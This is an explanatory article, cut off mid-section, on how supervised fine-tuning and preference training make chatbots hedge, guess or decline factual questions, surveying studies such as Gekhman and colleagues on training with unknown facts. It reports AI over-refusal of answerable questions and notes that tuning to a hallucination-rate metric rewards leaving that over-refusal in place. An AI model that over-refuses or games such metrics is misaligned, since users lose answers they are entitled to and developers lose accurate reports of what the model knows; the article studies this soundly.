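# How human demonstrations and preference feedback teach chatbots to hedge or decline

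## How chatbots are tuned after pretraining, and what counts as caution

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When asked a factual question, it may state an answer flatly, give an answer with a warning that it could be wrong, or say that it does not know. The kind of reply depends partly on the facts the model learned from its original training text. It also depends on a later and much smaller round of training, in which developers train the model to imitate answers that people wrote and then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. This later training can make a model more or less cautious about facts.

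### What a pretrained model does

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Developers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Doing this well requires many facts, since the next word of an encyclopedia article is often a name or a date. But the training objective doesn't involve answering anyone, so a pretrained model, or base model, just continues the text it is given.

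The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. It also prints real outputs from two models given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, gave George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, John McCain and a lot of stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

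Both models had the fact, and tuning changed the text they produced around it. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes the company's early tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities the model already had, using less than 2% of the computing power and data that pretraining took. Lambert thinks this picture fits light tuning better than today's leading models, whose developers spend a growing share of their computing on the later stages of training. This picture remains a reasonable first approximation for plain factual recall.

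A base model has no settled habit of admitting ignorance either. It will produce "I don't know" when the surrounding text makes those words likely, so early users had to write prompts that did so. The paper on the tuned successor to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, includes a sample GPT-3 prompt of this kind. In it, the user writes a short quiz that answers questions about Batman and George Lucas but gives a question mark for the invented words "torsalplexity" and "Devz9", hoping the model will continue the pattern.

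### Three stages: the example of InstructGPT

That successor was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made its default model for developers in January 2022. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained how it differed from GPT-3. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might discuss theories of gravity and the Big Bang, as if continuing a web page. InstructGPT answered with a sentence about people who went to the Moon and took pictures. OpenAI (2022) used the same methods for ChatGPT, which it launched later that year, with small changes in how it collected the data.

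Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they called labelers, and gave them a screening test. The work then proceeded in three stages.

For **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, labelers wrote example answers to prompts, and these prompt-answer pairs are the demonstration data. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts, and customers submitted the rest. SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but developers usually apply it only to the answer. This makes the model more likely to produce, token by token, what the labeler wrote. The median answer to a labeler-written prompt was only 18 tokens long, which leaves little room for caveats.

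**Reward modelling.** For 33,207 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These comparisons are the preference data. From them the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The number has a precise meaning only when two answers to the same prompt stand side by side:

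$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,A)$ is the reward model's score for $A$. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers $A$ to $B$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If $A$ scores 1 point higher, it is 73%, and if $A$ scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts $r$ until the formula assigns high probability to the choices labelers made.

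The score in this formula predicts a rater's choice. It doesn't measure truth directly, and it reflects accuracy only as far as raters notice accuracy and care about it. Raters also sometimes disagree. Two of the InstructGPT labelers made the same choice about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models trained on only some of the labelers. The models predicted those labelers' choices 72% of the time and the other labelers' choices 70% of the time, so they predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

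**Reinforcement learning.** The last stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human judgements. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization changed the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Together with the collection of preferences, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its core objective is

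$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

In this expression, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model, its starting point, gives the same answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training prompts and the answers the chatbot writes to them. The logarithm grows as an answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, so the second term penalizes drifting away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those the labelers compared. Without it, training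 tends to produce strange text that scores well but that nobody would like. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text to limit the damage to the model's performance on academic tests.

For InstructGPT, $\beta$ was 0.02, which restrains the model only weakly. The model that maximises the core objective exactly has $\pi(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the odds of answer $A$ against answer $B$ grow by a factor of $e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta}$. A reward lead of just 0.092 multiplies the odds by 100, yet by the preference formula it corresponds to raters who favour $A$ only about 52 times in 100. A preference for or against caveats that is too slight to notice in the raw data could therefore, in principle, make a rare phrasing the usual one. Actual training stops well short of the exact optimum, so the real amplification is smaller,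 though InstructGPT still ended up hedging on some simple questions.

Current pipelines keep this basic structure, but other language models now supply many of the ratings that people used to give. Developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance to mathematics problems, and rewards correct ones.

### Hedging, abstention and over-refusal

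Hedging means giving an answer while stating doubt about it, or offering several answers without choosing one. "I think the bridge opened in 1911, but I'm not certain" is a hedge. Abstention means declining to answer a factual question, usually with "I don't know". Both are meant to avoid hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Too much caution can lead to over-refusal, in which the model abstains on a question it could have answered correctly. OpenAI listed this among ChatGPT's limitations at launch and explained that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could get right.

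The line between hedging and abstention varies from study to study. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and counts a reply that disclaims having an answer and then suggests one as partial abstention. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) have the model write an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and count every "unsure" as an abstention even though the reply contains an answer. Abstention rates from different papers are hard to compare because the same reply could be a hedge in one and an abstention in another.

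A hedge is useful to the reader only if the doubt it expresses matches the chance of error. This match is called calibration. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. A model can be calibrated without ever declining a question. For example, a model that guesses every answer, labels each guess "30% confident" and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

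Refusing a harmful request differs from being cautious about facts, although the two often sound the same. Wen and colleagues distinguish three grounds for declining: the question itself (it may be ambiguous or beyond what anyone could know), the model's knowledge, and human values such as safety and privacy. Caution about facts rests mainly on the model's knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of matched prompts to compare refusals based on knowledge with those based on safety. One of their templates asks how to find somebody's phone number. There is nothing to know if the person is fictional, but if the person is real and the number is private, the model should withhold it whether or not it knows the number. Each set also included two nearly identical prompts that the model should answer normally.

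The researchers then measured how the internal activity of six models, three standard and three that they had tuned further, shifted between an answerable prompt and its refused counterpart. The average shifts for missing knowledge and for safety pointed in similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals did much worse on safety refusals, at 58% to 63%, where chance is 50%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which also covers unclear questions, likewise reports directions that are only partly shared.

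Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so these results come from clean cases. Still, they give a reason to expect spillover between the two kinds of refusal, and the researchers observed some. When they trained a model to refuse unsafe requests first and unanswerable questions afterwards, it gave substantially fewer correct answers to ordinary knowledge questions. Training in the reverse order largely avoided this problem.

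### Known and unknown facts, answered or declined

Whether a model is right to abstain depends on what it could have said instead. Researchers therefore classify facts as known or unknown by whether the model can produce them correctly when asked repeatedly. Each study sets its own cut-off. An and Xu count a question as known if the model answered it correctly before the abstention training, and unknown if it answered wrongly. This takes little computation, but it misclassifies questions when the model guesses correctly by luck or slips on something it knows. A stricter study might draw ten answers and require most of them to be right.

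Crossing the two kinds of fact with the two kinds of behaviour gives four cases.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Known fact** | Right answer | Over-refusal |
| **Unknown fact** | Hallucination, barring a lucky guess | Warranted abstention |

Ideally, training for caution would teach a model to decline every question whose answer it doesn't know and to keep answering the others. No training method separates the two groups perfectly, so in practice the model declines some questions whose answers it knows. An and Xu also count, separately, the known questions that the model gets wrong after training, because tuning can damage knowledge as well as hide it.

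Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on the other 40. Tuning it in two different ways produces Model A, which answers every question, and Model B, which declines 30 of the questions the original model got wrong and, by mistake, 6 of those it got right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 36 |
| Accuracy (right answers among all questions) | 60% | 54% |
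| Precision (right answers among answered questions) | 60% | 84% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers among all non-correct responses) | 100% | 22% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 20 | 44 |

Model A's accuracy is six points higher, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy will rank it first, even though it gives four times as many wrong answers. Model B has higher precision, since 54 of its 64 answers are right, but precision doesn't reflect how many questions went unanswered. A model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would have a precision of 100%.

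The hallucination rate used here comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the right answer. This rate can rise even when a model improves. If Model B stopped over-refusing, it would have 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22% to 25% because the six needless abstentions would no longer count in the denominator. A developer who tuned for this number alone would have a reason to leave over-refusal in place.

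The net score, which is also the main measure in AA-Omniscience, on a scale from −100 to 100, is harder to game. Letting one wrong answer cancel one right answer is a choice, and a heavier penalty would favour models that decline more. A model that declines everything scores zero, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. An and Xu avoid this by combining two scores, one for answering known questions correctly and one for declining unknown ones, so that a zero on either makes the total zero. Model B scores 0.83 on this measure, while Model A and a model that always declines both score 0.

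Real models can differ as much as those in the example. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about particular people, places and things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the subject correctly in 38.80% of cases. Llama gave false descriptions in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama declined more often. (These are shares of all responses. Under the stricter definition of "hallucination rate", which counts only responses that weren't correct, the rates are 49% and 96%.) On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and the best net score, 4.8.

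Models still differed widely a year later. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, plots knowledge against the share of a model's non-correct responses that are abstentions. All six Jais 3 models score near the top on abstention, while two of the three leading models in the comparison score near the bottom and almost always guess.

A high rate of declining is harder to interpret than a high rate of error. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions on *KGHaluBench*, which cites them as examples of over-abstaining. That may be right, but the rate alone doesn't show which abstentions were warranted and which were needless. Finding out requires testing what each model would have answered if pressed.

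## Why copying human answers can teach a model to guess

Supervised fine-tuning trains a chatbot to reproduce what a person wrote. The person usually had grounds for writing it, such as a memory of the fact or a web page, but the training example contains only the question and the answer. A model that learns to write such answers without the knowledge behind them has learned to guess. Conversely, a model that copies people who know less than it does can learn to express doubt it doesn't need.

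### When the writer and the model know different things

Suppose labelers answer many questions about when bridges opened, and look up every date. For one particular bridge, pretraining has left the model with a 50% probability on 1911, 30% on 1912 and 20% on 1913. SFT pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies with which writers give each answer, as far as the model can predict them from the question. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer and $h$ the information that the writer had and the model lacks, in this case the date. The best possible imitator then follows

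$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_h P(h\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,h)$$

The factor $P(a\mid q,h)$ is the probability that a person who has the information $h$ would write the answer $a$. The factor $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to $h$ given only the question. Drawing an answer from this sum gives the same result as guessing the date and then writing as if one had looked it up. The model therefore writes "The bridge opened in 1911" 50% of the time, "1912" 30% of the time and "1913" 20% of the time. It never adds that it is unsure, because a person who had looked up the date wouldn't. If its probabilities are well calibrated, its answers are right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The user sees only the answer that was drawn, not the probabilities of the three dates.

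Copying human answers can also teach a model to decline questions it could answer. Suppose labelers can answer 80 out of 100 questions on some subject and honestly write "I don't know" for the other 20. If nothing in a question indicates whether the labeler knew the answer, a model imitates them best by declining 20% of the time, however much it knows. A model that knows 95 of the answers would decline about 19 of the questions it could answer, while a model that knows only 30 would guess at about 56 questions. Real questions do contain hints, since facts that are obscure to people are often obscure to models too, so the mismatch is usually milder, but how often the model declines still depends on what the labelers knew rather than on what the model knows.

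The labeler and the model can differ in skill as well as in knowledge. A labeler who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit will skip the calculator on sums it gets wrong. Making the model more capable doesn't solve the problem, because training by imitation doesn't compare the model's confidence with its own accuracy. Developers could try to put everything the labeler knew into the prompt, but if they leave something out, the model will guess without any sign that it is guessing.

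### Han Solo, and learning from another chatbot

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, discussed this problem in a public lecture in April 2023, available as the UC Berkeley podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman compared a model's stored knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. If a training example gives the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains that fact, the model learns to output stored knowledge. But if an example names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain that fact, the model learns to answer anyway. Training on wrong answers can also teach a model to withhold facts that are in the graph. The people who write demonstrations can't easily avoid either mistake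 because they usually don't know what the graph contains.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, took up Schulman's argument the same month and described two things that could happen when a model trains on a fact it doesn't know. It might memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, since developers want a model that can answer questions outside the training set. Or it might generalise from the example and learn to make things up. Goldberg limited the argument to questions that rely on stored knowledge. It doesn't apply to writing fiction, or to summarising a supplied document, where the model has the same text as the human writer. Both Schulman and Goldberg saw reinforcement learning as the remedy, because it can penalise bad guesses.

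They also extended the argument to models that learn from another model's answers. In early 2023, developers were tuning small open models on the output of OpenAI's systems, a method associated with the Alpaca model. Here the larger system takes the place of the well-informed writer. Goldberg predicted that the copy would make up answers where the original knew the facts, and would decline some questions that it could answer but the original couldn't. Goldberg reported no experiment to test this. Gudibande and colleagues studied such copies in 2023. According to *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024), they found that tuning mostly passes on the style of the training answers. A model can then sound as confident as the original without having its knowledge.

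### Training on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in a controlled experiment. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short closed-book questions, which the model had to answer from memory. The questions were built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out which facts the model could already recall, the researchers put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four other questions and answers as examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's single most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

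| Category | Most likely answer over ten prompts | Random samples | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model didn't know, and tuned a copy of the model on each. They tested each copy at early stopping, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked (after 5 to 10 passes through the data), and after 50 passes, by which time it reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered facts that weren't in the training sets, so the model could answer them only with what it had learned in pretraining.

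It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At early stopping it had picked up most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. The harm came later, as the model learned the rest. A simple linear equation fitted the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

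$K$ and $U$ are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. When half the training examples are known and half are unknown, learning all the known ones adds 3.65 percentage points to accuracy, and then learning all the unknown ones subtracts 4.15. Gekhman and colleagues measured almost exactly this loss on such a set, where accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after the long training run.

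Training sets made up of a single category show the damage more clearly.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions: early stopping | All test questions: long run | Highly known facts: early stopping | Highly known facts: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
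| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model got only 55.8% of highly known facts right, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. The length of training can't fully explain the drop, because a model trained just as long on highly known facts still got 98.4% right. The best training data were facts that the base model got right only some of the time. Training on them made the model more reliable on other facts of this kind, so a developer who used only highly known facts would lose some accuracy.

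The training also harmed the model's answers to kinds of question that were absent from the training set. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are located could make the model worse at saying who founded something. The coefficients were smaller for these questions, at +3.2 and −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general behaviour of answering questions without knowing the answers.

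The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The imitation argument predicts a shift from declining to guessing, but the models in these runs answered every question, so the experiment couldn't detect one. It did find that models began giving wrong answers about facts they had known, which either a habit of guessing or ordinary forgetting might cause. Relabelling the unknown examples "I don't know" prevented the later loss of accuracy, but that result fits both explanations because relabelling removes the new facts as well as the lesson to guess.

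### Does full fine-tuning teach the fact instead?

Readers of Goldberg's essay objected in the comments that Schulman's explanation seems to depend on tuning changing only how the model uses its stored knowledge, not the knowledge itself. They argued that if developers update all the parameters, training on the Han Solo question should add the film to the model's knowledge, much as pretraining would have done, so the model would learn a fact rather than a habit of guessing.

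The objection is largely right about the trained facts themselves. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) updated all the parameters of Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. By the end of training, the model answered 94.6% of the unknown questions correctly, but its accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set had fallen from a peak of 93% to 78%. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, that accuracy finished at 95.8%. The pattern also held for a larger Qwen model and for Llama 3.1 8B, so the earlier result wasn't limited to PaLM 2-S.

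A model can therefore get worse at other facts as it learns that the film is called *Solo*, and the two effects go together. Kaplan and colleagues tried updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model learned the question format and kept 93.1% accuracy on the known facts outside the training set, but learned only 1% of the new facts.

A model can lose some knowledge even when its training set contains no unknown facts. Li and colleagues tuned Qwen2-7B only on facts from the "maybe known" category. About 3% of the facts it hadn't known (2,459 of 71,855) rose into one of the top two categories, though none were in the training data. But 21% of its highly known facts (7,144 of 34,426) fell to a lower category. Part of this movement is chance, because the categories are based on random samples and some facts change category when the test is repeated.

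### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues also tested why a model gets known facts wrong after learning new ones. They invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of these new facts. With a million of them, the name-like places lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, and the codes lowered it by no more than 4. If new facts caused errors by teaching the model to guess, the names and codes should have been about equally harmful.

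With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for places named with pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two kinds of names that were partly code, and 10.3 points for fully name-like places. The loss was larger for the kinds of names whose internal representations in the base model more closely resembled those of real cities.

The researchers explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that pairs a representation of each subject with a direction for its answer. In this simplified account, one training step on a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

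$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\cdot\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ represent the two subjects, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the directions for answer $y$ and for the new fact's answer, $\bar u$ is the average direction under the model's current prediction, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the names have similar representations. A random code overlaps with Milan much less, so learning its country does little damage.

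Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, had already shown that some kinds of new knowledge do more damage than others. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They used further pretraining to teach a small Qwen model the facts for 2,000 of these people, leaving the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned all the model's parameters on questions about the four kinds of fact, using only unknown people for one kind and only known people for the other three. The model's accuracy on the kind taught with unknown people fell by more than half for people it had learned about in pretraining.

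The harm depended most on whether the training set still contained known examples of the same kind. A few questions about the universities of unknown people did much more harm when the set had no questions about the universities of known people. The overall share of unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues varied, therefore only partly predicts the harm. A demonstration set of mostly familiar material could still do damage if everything in it on one subject, such as a company's internal products, is new to the model.

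In a further experiment with reasoning questions, the damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Performance dropped by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. Dang and colleagues also found that training on new facts weakened the model's attention to the name in the question. Ending the training with known facts largely reversed this, and when they made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. This also helped with kinds of fact that the final portion didn't cover, which suggests that the model still had much of the knowledge but was failing to retrieve it.

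These results weaken the case that Gekhman and colleagues had found a learned habit of guessing, because interference between similar names and wordings accounts for much of what they saw. They don't refute the imitation argument, because both follow-ups measured accuracy on known facts, not how willing the model was to decline. The codes are also an imperfect test, since a habit a model learns on strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" might not carry over to ordinary city names.

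### Human-written answers and the willingness to decline

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a real demonstration dataset falls outside a model's knowledge. They took 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection, and had another model split each answer into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions and collected two answers to each. The model could consistently recall 79.4% of the claims, which suggests that about a fifth of the factual content written by volunteers was outside its knowledge.

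After ordinary SFT on these answers, the researchers asked the model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. It declined four times, and Wikipedia supported only 36% of its claims. A version trained on the much larger set of demonstrations for Tülu 3 did no better. It declined once, and 34% of its claims had support.

In the most informative test, Becker and colleagues trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The training sets differed only in the share of factual claims in the ordinary answers that the base model could recall.

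| Known claims in training answers | Biographies declined, of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is close to what the imitation argument predicts. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers contained only facts it knew declined often. A likely reason is that its training data consistently showed it answering when it knew the facts and refusing when it knew too little. The other two models' training answers included claims they didn't know, which made this pattern less consistent, and those models wrote a biography of almost everyone.

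The 100% version's caution cut unsupported claims to about 2,500, from about 6,500 in the 50% version, but it also cut supported claims by more than a third. On questions about a wider range of subjects, the effect was smaller, with 97, 45 and 22 refusals in 500. The experiment covers a single small model and dataset, and the average training answer contained fewer claims in the 0% version (12.6) than in the 100% version (16.5). Unlike with PaLM 2-S, the harm didn't grow steadily, since the 50% and 0% versions were about equally inaccurate.

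In an experiment that Gekhman and colleagues describe, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied the knowledge behind the training answers more directly. They tuned a model either on answers from the pretrained model or on answers from a version that could use retrieved documents. The answers from the version with retrieval drew on more information, but they made the tuned model less factual.

This suggests letting the base model write its own demonstrations, which takes little computation and ensures that the writer knows nothing the model doesn't. Becker and colleagues tried this and found no improvement, with 34% of claims in the biographies supported. The base model's long answers already contained guesses, so training on them taught the model to keep guessing. Checking, claim by claim, what the model could recall worked better but took far more computation.

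The forgetting seen in laboratory experiments seems to be milder in ordinary tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on a set of known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. Developers have still taken the risk seriously. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team aligned its demonstrations with what the model had learned in pretraining.

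### The objection from InstructGPT

Another commenter under Goldberg's essay read a chart in the InstructGPT paper as showing that the SFT models made things up less often than both GPT-3 and the RLHF models. If copying human answers teaches guessing, one might expect the SFT models to have made things up most often.

But Ouyang and colleagues measured this only on tasks that supply a text, such as summarizing an article, where the answer should add nothing to the source. InstructGPT added something in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The prompt in such tasks already contains the writer's information, so the model has no hidden $h$ to guess. SFT's good results here are therefore compatible with the imitation argument, which is about recall. The chart does count against any claim that RLHF reduces every kind of invention, although someone in the same thread pointed out that it pools models of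 different sizes and that SFT did better only at the largest size.

The same paper also tests the models on TruthfulQA, which comes closer to measuring recall because the models answer without a source text. It has 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. The results for the largest models follow.

| Model | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
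| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| RLHF with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

SFT made the model more truthful than GPT-3, so these figures don't support the strong claim that demonstrations make a model invent more than it did before tuning. But nearly all of the gain came from the model becoming more evasive, giving answers that were true but uninformative. The RLHF models were both more truthful and more informative.

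The table doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because its SFT model went through the demonstrations 16 times, while the RLHF models started from a different SFT model that had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The 16-pass model's predictions on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass, but Ouyang and colleagues kept training it because raters preferred the results of longer training. Early stopping protected known facts in the PaLM 2-S experiment, but developers who follow raters' preferences may not stop early. The comparison is also limited because TruthfulQA tests resistance to popular errors more than memory for obscure facts.

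A more recent comparison does test obscure facts. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, published a version after each stage of tuning, and Becker and colleagues asked each version for the same 500 biographies. The SFT version declined 9 times, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. The next version, trained directly on preference data without a separate reward model, declined 200 times, and 45.7% of its claims were supported. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the figures were 229 and 51.8%. The number of supported claims rose slightly over the three stages, from 4,638 to 4,860, so the added caution didn't reduce the total amount of correct information. On the wider range of subjects, where the SFT version was already right more often, the share of supported claims barely changed, from 77.9% to 78.5%.

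## Demonstrations that say "I don't know"

A labeler who writes demonstrations usually can't tell which facts the model lacks, but a developer can find out by asking the model the questions. The developer can then keep the demonstration answers the model can already produce and replace the others with "I don't know". Researchers call this refusal-aware fine-tuning. It is ordinary SFT on altered data, and it gets models to decline many questions they would otherwise get wrong, along with some they could have answered.

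### The recipe

The method needs a set of questions with reference answers. Many studies use TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia questions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each training question from the model, typically ten.
2. Compare them with the reference answer and work out the share that is right.
3. Choose a cut-off between 0 and 1.
4. If the share reaches the cut-off, use a right answer as the training target. If it falls short, use "I don't know".
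5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and their targets.

Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each. It names the capital of Australia correctly every time, gets the opening year of a certain bridge right four times, and never correctly names the architect of a small-town library.

| Question | Right answers | Target with a cut-off of 0.1 | Target with a cut-off of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
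| Capital of Australia | 10 of 10 | "Canberra" | "Canberra" |
| Opening year of the bridge | 4 of 10 | "1911" | "I don't know" |
| Architect of the library | 0 of 10 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

Researchers have used both cut-offs. The choice matters only for the bridge, whose date the model sometimes gets right. The low cut-off trains the model to state that date, though its answer is wrong more often than right, while the high one trains it to withhold the date.

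### Why the placement of the labels matters

The tuned model also has to decline unknown questions that weren't in its training set. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of how it can learn to do so. When a training question is familiar, pretraining has already linked it to its answer, and SFT can build on that link. When the question is unfamiliar, there is little to build on. The model can still reduce its training loss on the unfamiliar examples as a group by responding to all of them in the same way, with a "blind guess" that ignores the question:

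$$P_{\text{unf}}(y)=\arg\min_{P(y)}\sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}\big(P(y),\,s_i\big)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P(y)$ is a single probability distribution over responses, used for every question. Kang and colleagues proposed that a model learns this distribution during tuning and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

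In SFT the loss on a target $s_i$ is $-\log P(s_i)$, so a model that doesn't know the answers minimizes its loss by matching how often each target occurs. Suppose 100 unfamiliar questions have 100 different answers. The model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1%, for a loss of about 4.6 per question. If all 100 targets are "I don't know", it can give that reply a probability of 100% and bring the loss to zero. The relabelled examples are therefore very easy to learn, provided the model can tell unfamiliar questions from familiar ones.

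The researchers first tested this idea on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They built two training sets, both with the right answers to familiar questions spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in one set, but were half B and half C in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even set moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the other model moved towards half B and half C. This is better evidence for a learned habit of guessing than the accuracy losses Gekhman and colleagues measured, because interference between similar names wouldn't favour two particular letters.

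They then tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on TriviaQA. A question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of the pretrained model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. The three training sets differed only in their targets.

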